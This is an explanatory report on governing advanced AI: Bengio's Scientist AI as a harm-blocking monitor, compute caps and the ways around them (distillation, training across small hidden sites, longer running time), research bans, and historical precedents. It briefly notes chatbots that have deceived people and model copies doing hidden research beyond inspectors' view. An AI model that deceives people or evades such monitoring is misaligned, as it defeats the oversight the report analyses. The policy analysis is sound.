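Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, would rather build an AI without goals. In February 2025 he and his co-authors proposed a "Scientist AI" with two parts. One would produce theories to explain the available data, and the other would answer questions by weighing those theories by how probable they are. The system would not act in the world. It would also try to explain why someone said each sentence in its training data instead of imitating the sentence. Bengio sees imitation as a danger because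 people lie and want to survive, while Byrnes sees it as the main reason today's models are fairly well behaved. They could both be right, because a system without goals would have less need for the good behavior that today's models learn by imitating people.

A Scientist AI could be used to supervise an ordinary AI agent. Before each action, it would estimate the probability of harm and block the action if that probability was above a limit. The limit would have to be very low, because an agent that takes a million actions a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, would cause harm about once a day on average. It is hard to check whether a system estimates such small probabilities correctly.

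In 2024 Bengio and colleagues worked out a cautious way to make these estimates and tried it on a simulated slot machine that could explode. Bengio founded a nonprofit called LawZero in June 2025 to build the full system, with about $30 million in initial funding, far less than a frontier model costs. Its early work was mostly theory and small experiments. Someone could turn a finished Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answers. Its safety would therefore partly depend on who used it.

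A second proposal, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, came from David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Bengio and others in May 2024. It requires a mathematical model of the world, a precise definition of safety, and a program that proves the AI's actions will meet that definition, either with certainty or with at least a stated probability. If the model of the world is wrong, the system can be dangerous even when the proof is valid.

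Researchers have proved useful things about small networks. In 2017 a team at Stanford checked 45 networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions. They proved, for example, that a network would never report "clear of conflict" when another plane was straight ahead and approaching, within a stated range of distances and speeds. Each network had only about 13,000 parameters, while GPT-3 has more than ten million times as many. The aircraft problem was also unusually easy to describe, with five numbers as input and five possible pieces of advice. Nobody has an equally precise description of harm to a person or a society.

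For now, checking what an AI produces is more practical than checking the AI itself. A model can write a program together with a proof that the program meets its specification, and a small, trusted checker can verify the proof whatever the model's architecture. This works with today's language models and would work just as well with a design that nobody understood. But it covers only tasks where people can state exactly what they want, which leaves out most of what companies now ask AI agents to do.

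## How well do compute caps work when algorithms improve?

Regulators can limit the compute for a training run without understanding the model's architecture or being able to read its reasoning. But a cap becomes less effective whenever researchers find a way to train a more capable model with the same compute. A strict cap could keep new models behind today's best for about 26 years at the lowest estimated rate of algorithmic improvement, but for only two and a half years at one of the highest.

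### Why compute attracts regulators

Anyone can copy software at almost no cost and send it across a border in seconds. In *How to not build AGI* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre instead likens large amounts of compute to enriched uranium, since both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce, and adds that compute is easy to count and audit. A small number of factories make virtually all the best AI chips, as Barnett points out in *The Closing Window* (2026), and only a handful of suppliers provide the memory and the machines that print the circuits.

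Large data centres are also hard to hide. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) expect intelligence services to easily find sites with 100,000 H100 chips from their size and electricity use, and probably sites with 10,000 too. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 could be quite difficult to find.

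Chips could enforce some rules automatically. Many phones already block software that the manufacturer hasn't approved. Aguirre suggests similar features that would report a chip's location, restrict which other chips it can connect to, or stop it after a licensed amount of work. Scher and colleagues think it would take another two to five years to make such features secure against governments, so they would start with human inspectors.

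The comparison with uranium has a weakness, because nobody has to supervise the people who use electricity from a nuclear plant. AI chips are used for all kinds of legitimate work, and checking what they are running can intrude on the privacy of everyone who uses them.

Barnett would limit training because it is much easier to control than the use of trained models. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The parameters of the best open-weight models take up about a terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Once a dangerous model exists, its developer can't prove to a rival country that every copy is gone.

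### Legal thresholds and proposed caps

Several laws already include compute thresholds, but exceeding them is legal and only triggers extra duties for the developer. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, both set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. They require large developers above it to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

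European officials can also designate a model on other grounds, so the threshold is formally only a presumption. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, expects it to matter more in practice, because officials can't evaluate every model and need a clear cutoff. The American threshold may already be too high. Anthropic says most of its 2026 Claude models do not exceed it, which would leave them outside the two states' definition of a frontier model.

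Three proposals go further and would ban training above a certain size:

- Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP worldwide. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored site.
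- A draft treaty that Andrea Miotti co-wrote also sets the ban at 10²⁴, but regulates models from 10²¹ upwards. Member countries would review the ban's threshold at least once a year.
- Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2025), would set the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP for training and also limit the running of a model to 10²⁰ FLOP per second, about the full speed of 100,000 H100s.

GPT-6 Astra, at an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, falls just under Aguirre's limit, so his cap would mainly stop the next increase in scale. Scher and colleagues' cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow only about a thousandth of Astra's compute, and less than a third of what DeepSeek-V3 used in 2024. They chose it because they did not expect models trained with that much compute to be dangerous with 2025 methods, and they wanted a margin for better methods. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much compute makes a model dangerous.

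### How fast would a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP erode?

If methods become g times more efficient each year, then after t years a training run at the cap will be as good as a run with gᵗ times as much compute today. The table applies four estimates of g to a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Its last column shows how long it would take for a run at the cap to match one with GPT-6 Astra's compute and today's methods.

| Gain per year | Source of the rate | Gain after five years | Time until a legal run matches GPT-6 Astra |
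|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | Byrnes, for learning algorithms alone | about 4-fold | 26 years |
| 1.9-fold (doubling every 13 months) | Forethought, for small training runs of a fixed size | about 25-fold | 11 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, for published models from 2012 to 2023 | 243-fold | 6 years |
| 16-fold | Scher, for models catching up with earlier ones from 2023 to 2025 | about a million-fold | 2.5 years |

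At the first rate, governments would have decades to make AI safe before they had to change the cap. At the last, the cap would fail in less time than many treaties take to negotiate. Even a single study can fail to rule out most of this range. In the conference version of their paper, Ho and colleagues give an interval of 2 to 22 months for how long the required compute takes to halve. Over five years, the required compute would therefore fall by a factor of between about 7 and a billion.

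As algorithms improve, a fixed compute cap can allow much more capable models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, took about as much training compute as its GPT-3, from 2020. GPT-3 answered about 44% of the questions on the MMLU exam correctly, and gpt-oss-20b about 85%. A cap at GPT-3's level would have allowed the newer model. But gpt-oss-20b also writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it benefited from research on much larger models, which the cap would have banned.

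A cap would probably erode at different speeds over time. At first, developers limited to 10²⁴ FLOP would be catching up with models that already exist. They could learn from those models' outputs and from published methods, so Scher's high rate might apply. Once they caught up, they would have no stronger model to copy. They would also lose the gains that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to using the same methods in ever larger runs, so one of the two lower rates might be a better guide.

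A compute cap could make a large difference even if better algorithms weaken it quickly at first. Suppose efficiency rose 16-fold a year until legal models matched GPT-6 Astra, and 1.9-fold a year after that. Five years after the cap began, legal training runs would have about five times the effective compute of Astra's. Without a cap, the fivefold annual growth in training compute would multiply Astra's compute by more than 3,000 in that time, or by about 100 if growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year, even before counting efficiency gains.

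Compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, for a combined 15-fold annual gain. If a cap held compute at today's frontier and changed nothing else, developers would need about two and a half years to make the progress they now make in one.

### Lowering the cap

Governments could keep lowering the cap as algorithms improve. The draft treaty's yearly reviews would allow this, and under the MIRI agreement the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately for 30 days. But a lower cap is harder to enforce. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ after five years, which is as much computation as 16 H100s can do in three days. With 16-fold yearly gains, it would have to fall to about 10¹⁸, which the same chips can do in a minute.

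Inspectors would also have to watch ever smaller groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022. If algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, the same model would take about 1,000 in 2024. By the same reasoning, the MIRI agreement's limit of 16 unmonitored H100s would have to fall below six after one year, below two after two years, and below one after three. After five years, the limit would be less than a tenth of an H100, which a good gaming computer would exceed.

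Chips are also getting cheaper, which doesn't change a cap set in FLOP but makes it more affordable to break. If chip prices keep falling at the rate Epoch AI measured and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a given model would be about 1,800 times cheaper to train after five years. A model that takes $500,000 worth of chips to train today could then take about $280 worth.

Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make the world forget a published method. He thinks governments would need some restrictions on research to hold back AI for more than a few months. Scher and colleagues include such restrictions in their agreement for the same reason.

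### Ways around a cap

#### Reinforcement learning

A rule might not count all of a model's training. The EU's threshold refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and Caputo doubts that it will capture the source of reasoning models' abilities unless officials interpret that wording quite broadly. California's law and the MIRI agreement both explicitly count reinforcement learning.

A cap on total training compute may not do enough to limit further training of an existing model, even when that training counts toward the total. In Toby Ord's illustration, the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3 added only about 9% to total training compute, so a cap would barely have affected it. Scher and colleagues' proposed agreement therefore includes a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on any further training of models that predate it.

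That limit would be strict by 2025 standards. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, of which its base model, DeepSeek-V3, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The extra training therefore used roughly seven times the limit, though the figures are too rough to give a precise ratio. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same training would fit within the limit after two years.

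#### Longer running time

A developer can also make a reasoning model such as o1 more capable without further training by letting it work longer on each problem. The MIRI agreement would let people keep running existing models, because Scher and colleagues don't consider those models catastrophically dangerous.

If that changed, governments would have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them. Barnett notes that this might still be manageable if dangerous results took so much compute that only large, already monitored sites could produce them. Aguirre's limit on running speed addresses the problem directly, but a model running on the 100,000 H100s it allows could still do a great deal of reasoning.

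#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, as with DistilBERT. If modern models could also be copied with 3% of the original training compute, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could reproduce most of the abilities of a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than GPT-4 used. A cap on new runs would then offer little protection against abilities that larger models already have, as long as people can still use those models.

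Aguirre's accounting rules in Keep the Future Human are meant to close this gap. If an AI produced some of the training data, the new model's total includes the compute used to create that AI. The count continues back through earlier models until it reaches a point where a person made a significant change. The total for a model trained on GPT-6 Astra's answers would therefore include all of Astra's training compute.

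This rule would be difficult to apply. Much of the text on the web now comes from chatbots, often without a label, so a developer who trained on recent web pages might not know what to count. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a simpler rule, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost more than $5 million.

#### Training across many small sites

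Chips in an ordinary training run exchange information constantly, so they have to be close together or have very fast connections. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method lets groups of chips work separately for hundreds of steps before they share results. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a method of this kind to train INTELLECT-1, a model with ten billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. The run used as many as 14 machines at a time, on three continents. By the 6ND rule, it took about 6 × 10²² FLOP, six times the level at which the MIRI agreement would require approval.

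Each machine had eight H100s, half the number the agreement would allow without monitoring. The agreement treats chips that work together as one group, so the run would still have been illegal without approval, but inspectors would have had to discover that the machines were connected. A hundred hidden groups of 16 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week if slow connections caused no delay.

Barnett suggests limiting the total memory of unmonitored groups of chips, lowering the permitted size, or having internet providers look for the pattern of data that such training produces. He concedes that skilled developers might disguise the pattern. A hundred groups of that size would also cost about $50 million in chips, and buying that many without attracting attention would be hard.

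### Wider access and a higher frontier

Better efficiency affects rich and poor developers differently. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that a given amount of money buys a better model, which benefits developers who were already ahead.

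Without a cap, the biggest spenders usually reach a new ability first, and others follow. Suppose a large company spends 1,000 times as much on a run as a small one. If threefold gains in efficiency and cheaper chips together make a given ability 4.5 times cheaper each year, the small company can match the large company's current model after about 4.6 years. With 16-fold gains in efficiency instead, it would take about 2.2 years. Pilz and colleagues want governments to use this delay to prepare, for instance by having the leading companies' models find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They warn that in some fields, such as biotechnology, attackers may keep the advantage even against better models.

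The delay can disappear if the leader releases its model's parameters or someone steals them. The leader can lengthen the delay by keeping its best methods secret.

A low cap would change this pattern, because the largest companies could no longer spend their money on larger runs. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for its costs, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP as efficient as DeepSeek-V3's would cost less than $2 million, which thousands of organisations could afford. Better methods would then improve all their models at about the same time, and any of them might be the first to train something dangerous. This is a good reason for the MIRI agreement to require approval for runs well below the size it bans. At the same price, a run at Aguirre's limit would cost nearly $2 billion, so for now regulators would have only a few companies to watch.

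### Would a cap build up an overhang?

A common objection to compute caps is that they only delay progress, which then comes all at once when companies put the chips and methods they have saved up into one very large training run.

At the chip speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, the largest known data centre could reach the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 11 minutes. In 100 days it could do about 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is 13,000 times the cap. If methods had also improved threefold a year for five years, matching that 100-day run with the methods available when the cap began would take about three million times the compute the cap allows.

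Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, generally favours being able to slow AI down. But in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), he lists overhangs among his concerns, because the built-up progress could harm a society that hasn't adapted to it. Safety researchers would face a similar problem, since they would have had no chance to study the intermediate models.

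But the jump would be less harmful than its size suggests. When a cap ended, AI would almost certainly be less advanced than if there had been no cap. The models that followed would arrive in quicker succession, but still later than they would have without the cap. Companies would also have less reason to buy chips if they couldn't use them for large training runs, although they would still need many to run existing models. The value of the delay would depend mostly on how much safety research people had done in the meantime.

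Governments could also raise the cap in small steps and test the new models at each one. This would prevent most of the jump, but somebody would have to decide when the next step was safe. Carlsmith thinks rival countries would find it difficult to make such decisions together without sharing their algorithms and other secrets. The plan also depends on the agreement lasting until the cap is lifted. If it collapsed during a crisis, countries would probably race to use their chips.

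The same idle capacity is dangerous while the cap is in force, because a country that openly broke the cap could make a lot of progress in AI before anyone stopped it. Scher and colleagues considered shutting down existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so people could keep using today's AI. Holding the chips in a few monitored sites would at least make it easier for other countries to disable them.

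### Would a cap push researchers towards something worse?

A cap could also change what researchers work on. Companies that couldn't build larger language models would still have money, chips and thousands of skilled employees, and might put them into methods that need little compute. People who doubt that language models can reach AGI sometimes worry about this. They see the enormous spending on language models as useful because it keeps talent and money away from approaches that might reach AGI.

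This concern has some support. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that an incentive may have steered researchers towards methods for large training runs, and a cap would reverse that incentive. Scher and colleagues warn that an agreement banning only machine learning might encourage people to develop kinds of AI it doesn't cover. The brain-like AI that Byrnes expects would need about a fiftieth of the compute that the MIRI cap allows, and 16 unmonitored H100s could train it in about two weeks.

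However, companies have strong reasons to look for cheaper methods even without a cap, since compute is one of their largest costs. LeCun left Meta to work on world models when no cap forced him to. A new approach would probably also need large computers at first, as Greenblatt argues, so a cap would delay it as well. If Byrnes is right that it needs hardly any hardware, a cap couldn't prevent it, but researchers might find it without a cap too, in which case pushing them towards new methods would affect when they found it.

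Limiting the supply of chips would probably slow other approaches more than a cap on individual runs would. Researchers need compute to test new ideas, and a cap on each run would still let them do as many small runs as they can afford. Forethought asks whether algorithms would have improved more slowly in the past if data centres hadn't grown. If so, holding back that growth would also slow the search for a new paradigm.

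Stopping language models might also discourage AI research of every kind. Investors have put so much money into AI mainly because language models have succeeded, and some of that money reaches people who work on alternatives. If governments banned larger models, investors would have to expect a ban on any other method that came close to AGI. Students might choose other careers. Governments might also find it easier to extend the ban once they had accepted that some AI was too dangerous to build.

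It is hard to predict which effect would be larger. If language models stopped improving, many disappointed investors would leave the field even without a ban. A ban would instead suggest that the technology is powerful enough for governments to fear, which could frighten off private investors but attract armies and secret state programmes. Losing funding would not necessarily end the research either. Neural network research survived decades in which few people worked on it and most experts expected little from it.

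The wording of a ban would probably affect how researchers and investors responded. A rule against large language models would encourage them to try other approaches. The first article of the MIRI agreement would prohibit developing superintelligence "by any means", so investors would have much less reason to expect a cheaper route to stay legal.

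## Can research on AI algorithms be restricted?

A compute cap becomes less effective as methods improve, so people who support a cap have a reason to restrict research too. Governments could probably slow research at the large AI companies, which rely on a few thousand identifiable people and a lot of hardware. It would be much harder to stop a small group with an unusual idea, and a compute cap also helps least in that case.

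The main proposals would restrict different things. MIRI's draft agreement would ban certain research. Plan A, from the scenario *AI 2040*, would make most frontier research public but limit how fast companies improve their algorithms. A bill in the US Congress would ban AI systems with certain abilities, regardless of how developers built them.

### MIRI's research ban

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they still support it because they think better methods would otherwise make their limit of 10²⁴ FLOP ineffective. This could happen gradually or suddenly. By the estimate they use, the transformer alone equalled about two years of normal progress. A different kind of AI might also need so little compute that the limit would not apply to it.

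Their agreement would restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for training across many separate sites or for getting around the compute limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The rules would restrict chip research partly because more efficient chips use less electricity, which makes a secret data centre easier to hide. They would cover machine learning first, but could expand to brain-inspired AI and other approaches that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Research on a specific use, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

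The agreement would ban some of the restricted research and allow the rest under supervision. An office with a representative from every member country would decide which research to ban and which to supervise, and could change the definitions as AI changed. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the members of an Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, could veto the office's decisions. Countries would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing banned research.

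Inspectors could catch some violations by examining training runs. Developers would need approval for runs above 10²² FLOP and could use only approved methods in them. An unfamiliar algorithm in the code would suggest that someone had done banned research.

But smaller runs would need no approval, and important research has often used little computing power. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, 1/250 of the level at which inspectors would start to look. The agreement would leave groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, an amount MIRI compares to what a well-funded university lab has. At full speed, 16 H100s could repeat all the transformer experiments in less than an hour.

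### Watching the researchers

Because so much research can be done on a few chips, enforcing the ban would depend mainly on monitoring people. Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields, punished violations and took reports from anyone who made a banned discovery by accident. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, track their jobs, and place auditors inside former AI companies.

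Scher and colleagues think restricting this research is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. They counted 2,708 listed contributors to six models or model families, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3. Because some companies, such as Anthropic, don't publish enough to be counted, Scher and colleagues estimate the total for top AI companies at about 5,000. Far fewer people may be essential. David Luan, who led an Amazon AI lab, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge compute budget to develop a frontier model.

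These figures mostly describe people who build large language models at rich companies. Only eight people wrote the transformer paper, and someone who invents a different kind of AI may not work for any of those companies. Scher and colleagues think millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

The agreement would also encourage whistleblowers. Employers could not dismiss people who reported violations in good faith or enforce confidentiality agreements against them, and member countries would offer them and their families asylum. Governments could also pay researchers to work on something else. An international centre established in 1994 paid former Soviet nuclear scientists to do peaceful work, so that they would have less reason to sell their skills.

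Two details could make cheating easier. A researcher's own government may oversee the interviews, and few people would reveal a secret state project with one of its officials in the room. Short-notice inspections need the Executive Council's unanimous approval, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites.

### Plan A: more compute, slower algorithms

*AI 2040* is by the AI Futures Project, which also wrote *AI 2027*. It proposes Plan A, a deal between the United States and China. Forethought explains that the plan would let training runs grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while slowing algorithmic progress.

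That is a millionfold increase in about nine years, or 4.6-fold a year, close to the recent rate. If better methods currently add a threefold gain each year, developers would need about 21 months to make the progress they now make in a year if algorithms stopped improving. If compute were frozen instead and algorithms kept improving, the same progress would take about two and a half years.

*Additional research for Plan A* argues for letting compute grow in order to make AI safer. Its reason is that a new algorithm helps a secret project as soon as it leaks, while even a million new chips in a monitored data centre don't.

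Plan A would also steer companies towards improvements that are hard to copy, such as large collections of training tasks, software adapted to particular hardware, and methods that work best at a large scale. For example, the transformer's advantage over older networks grew about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. If a new method scaled similarly, a secret project with a hundredth of the compute would get only about a sixth of the advantage.

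*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists the plan's four principles. Governments would prevent a rapid intelligence explosion, make frontier research public, let companies in several countries reach similar abilities, and make progress reversible in case the deal collapsed. In an interview posted by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors of the AI 2027 scenario, describes the pace of research he wants as "progress every year but it's not crazy".

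A transparency rule would require companies to publish their architectures, training methods and safety techniques. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* supports this because people could find out which practices are frightening and stop them. Companies would also have less reason to race for a new method if they had to share it. But people working on secret projects could read the publications too, so if someone discovered a dangerous method that needed little compute, the rule would help spread it around the world. Transparency therefore makes much more sense if dangerous methods need large data centres.

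According to AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a post on further research, Tom Davidson objects that the extra compute would be "dry tinder" that companies could quickly use for an intelligence explosion if the deal collapsed. *Plan A* responds that each side would hold kill switches for the other's new chips. Those switches would have to work during a crisis between the two countries, after both governments had had years to look for ways around them.

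### The Sanders and Casar bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks. It would also ban AI that people could easily modify to reach that level, and AI that could disempower humanity.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ operations or more. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

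The bill's most far-reaching clause covers "precursor" traits. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six of these traits, which "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Another is the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds the abilities to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions.

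Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any one of these traits, even inside a company. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

Reason objects that the bill would outlaw AI that companies already use. The sponsors claimed in their press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI systems, but Reason's objection looks right, judging by the text it quotes. GLM 5.3, the model that hacked Firefox in a test, is open-weight, so a ban on possession could apply to everyone who has downloaded it. Many ordinary chatbots have also deceived people. A workable law would have to state how strong each ability must be before the ban applies.

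In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He thinks the narrower bill could win some Republican support. When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the broader bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

A narrower bill would avoid arguments about deception and weapons, but it would still have to distinguish AI that helps researchers from AI that replaces them. Banning all AI help would stop work that AI companies do every day, but a ban only on fully automated research might take effect too late, because METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI even though people still did the most important work.

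Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the original bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, although several employees of leading AI companies supported it. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety advocacy group, praised the sponsors but asked for "a more measured approach".

### Does a compute cap make a research ban unnecessary?

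Forethought argues that a ban on algorithms research is less necessary than people think if governments cap compute, and less effective if compute keeps growing. Both conclusions hold only if most algorithmic gains depend on the scale of compute.

MIRI justifies its ban partly by assuming that the compute needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. If much of that fall came from using the same methods in larger training runs, it would slow once a cap stopped the runs from growing. At Forethought's lower rate for small runs, a run at MIRI's cap would match GPT-6 Astra after 11 years instead of six, so governments would have more time before they needed to restrict research.

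If compute keeps growing, as in Plan A, good ideas become easier to notice every year, and so harder for regulators to hide. Forethought imagines a world where nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026. A good transformer would then be 1,000 times as efficient as an LSTM, and even a badly made one might be 100 times as efficient, so researchers wouldn't need much skill to notice the improvement. Larger runs might also make entirely new methods worthwhile.

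This is a serious but perhaps not fatal problem for Plan A. The plan could still work if some scale-dependent methods were discovered, as long as inspectors can stop companies from using them in their largest training runs. A secret project with fewer chips would benefit less from these methods.

The evidence for scale-dependence comes mostly from pretraining loss. Forethought calls it "deeply uncertain" whether the same holds for reinforcement learning, which has probably brought the largest recent jump in ability. Reinforcement learning probably does work better at scale, though nobody has measured how much better, because a model has to solve a task at least occasionally before training can reward it, and small models stop improving sooner.

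Better data may also be an exception, because Patel and Han found that it helped a great deal even in small training runs. A cap on computing power would therefore still allow a good deal of progress that a research ban could stop, at least as measured by the easy tests they used.

The first half of the argument would fail for a new kind of AI that needed little compute, such as the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects, because a cap on compute would not stop anyone from training it. The second half would not apply either, since a method that works on a few chips doesn't become more obvious in a giant data centre. Governments would need to stop the research itself, but this is the research that a ban is least likely to detect.

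### What happened to earlier restrictions

#### Nuclear fission

In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked his colleagues not to publish experiments that showed whether splitting uranium could start a chain reaction. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris refused and published its results that spring. In April German scientists told their government that nuclear explosives might be possible.

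Secrecy worked better from 1940, when American scientists and journals agreed to hold back papers on fission. One unpublished result showed that very pure graphite would work in a reactor. German researchers rejected graphite, partly because of a misleading measurement, and depended on scarce heavy water.

But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on fission. He took this as a sign that they were working on a bomb, and he wrote to Stalin to urge work on a Soviet one. With help from spies, the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, four years after the United States.

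After World War II, the United States made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside the government. In 1979 the government used this rule to block the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. Scher and colleagues note that the courts have never settled whether the rule is constitutional.

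Secrecy helped slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but so did the difficulty of obtaining enriched uranium or plutonium, which a country needs even if it knows how to build a bomb. The nuclear precedent therefore applies better to AI methods that need huge data centres than to methods that run on a few chips.

#### Cryptography

Encryption is a closer comparison because, like AI algorithms, it consists of mathematics and software. In 1973 a mathematician at GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, found a way for two people to send secret messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ's secrecy delayed public knowledge of the method by four years, until researchers at MIT found it independently and described it publicly in 1977.

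Until 1996 the United States treated encryption software as a weapon, and people needed a licence to export it. The State Department told Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, that the rule applied to an encryption program he wanted to publish. He sued in 1995, and a federal judge ruled the next year that source code is speech. An appeals panel also ruled in his favour in 1999. The full appeals court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing, so the appeals court left no binding ruling.

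Because of the export rules, American companies sold weaker encryption abroad for years. But the rules did not stop the ideas or the software from spreading. The encryption program PGP, released in 1991, soon reached users around the world.

#### The Asilomar moratorium

In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues to pause some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until February 1975, when about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced it with safety rules. These still prohibited the riskiest experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs. The US government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as evidence grew that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

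Asilomar shows that researchers will sometimes restrict themselves. But the biologists paused only a few kinds of experiment, for less than a year, and many depended on government grants. The rules soon came under commercial pressure. In 1977, scientists in San Francisco racing to copy the insulin gene used a piece of DNA that the government had not yet approved. An AI ban would have to last much longer, in an industry that spends close to $1 trillion a year.

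### Free speech and definitions

In the United States, a ban on publishing AI research would face the same constitutional objections as the rules on encryption and the hydrogen bomb. An agreement with China would not remove those objections, because a treaty can't override constitutional rights. The courts might accept a narrow ban on information that could cause a catastrophe, but a ban on whole areas of computer science would be much harder to defend.

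Governments have more freedom to restrict what people do with an idea. They can refuse to fund a project or forbid a company to use an untested method in a large training run. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries could start by restricting publishing and funding. In the United States, funding would be much easier to restrict than publishing. A publishing ban would also change little at the leading American companies, which already keep their best methods secret. It would mainly affect universities and companies such as DeepSeek.

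Dangerous research is also difficult to define in advance. MIRI's agreement allows research on a specific use if it doesn't advance general abilities. Google's researchers designed the transformer for translation, and in 2017 few people could have known that it would advance general abilities. A detailed list of banned topics would be clearer, but secret projects would also learn from it where to look, as Flyorov once did from the silence in American journals.

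Improvements to training data are even harder to regulate, because much of the work consists of choosing web pages or writing clear explanations. A rule covering all of this work would also restrict many activities outside AI research, but exempting it would leave one of the main sources of recent progress unregulated.

### Secret research

Scher and colleagues expect intelligence services to notice a secret project with many researchers and AI chips. They concede that a few people with ordinary hardware could work on a different kind of AI without attracting attention. Legal penalties and the loss of funding and colleagues would still discourage many people from trying. But a ban that nearly everyone obeys may still fail if a handful of people can finish the work.

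Governments could hide more computing power. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, one commenter cites a median estimate that a secret project would have computing power equal to 1.5 million H100s, as much as the largest data centre known today. Another commenter replies that this figure doesn't account for the chance that someone detects the project. If the estimate is roughly right, a secret state project could use many compute-heavy methods, so Plan A's preference for such methods would offer less protection.

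Counting researchers also works only while people do the research. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that it was not obvious that running existing models could advance superintelligence by much. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that this has changed. Thousands of copies of a model could do research in one data centre, without the conference visits or asylum requests that can reveal what human researchers are doing. Inspectors could find the many chips that the copies would need, but they would also have to know what the models were working on. Scher and colleagues warn that such checks could become more expensive or even impossible as AI improves.

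### The cost to safety research

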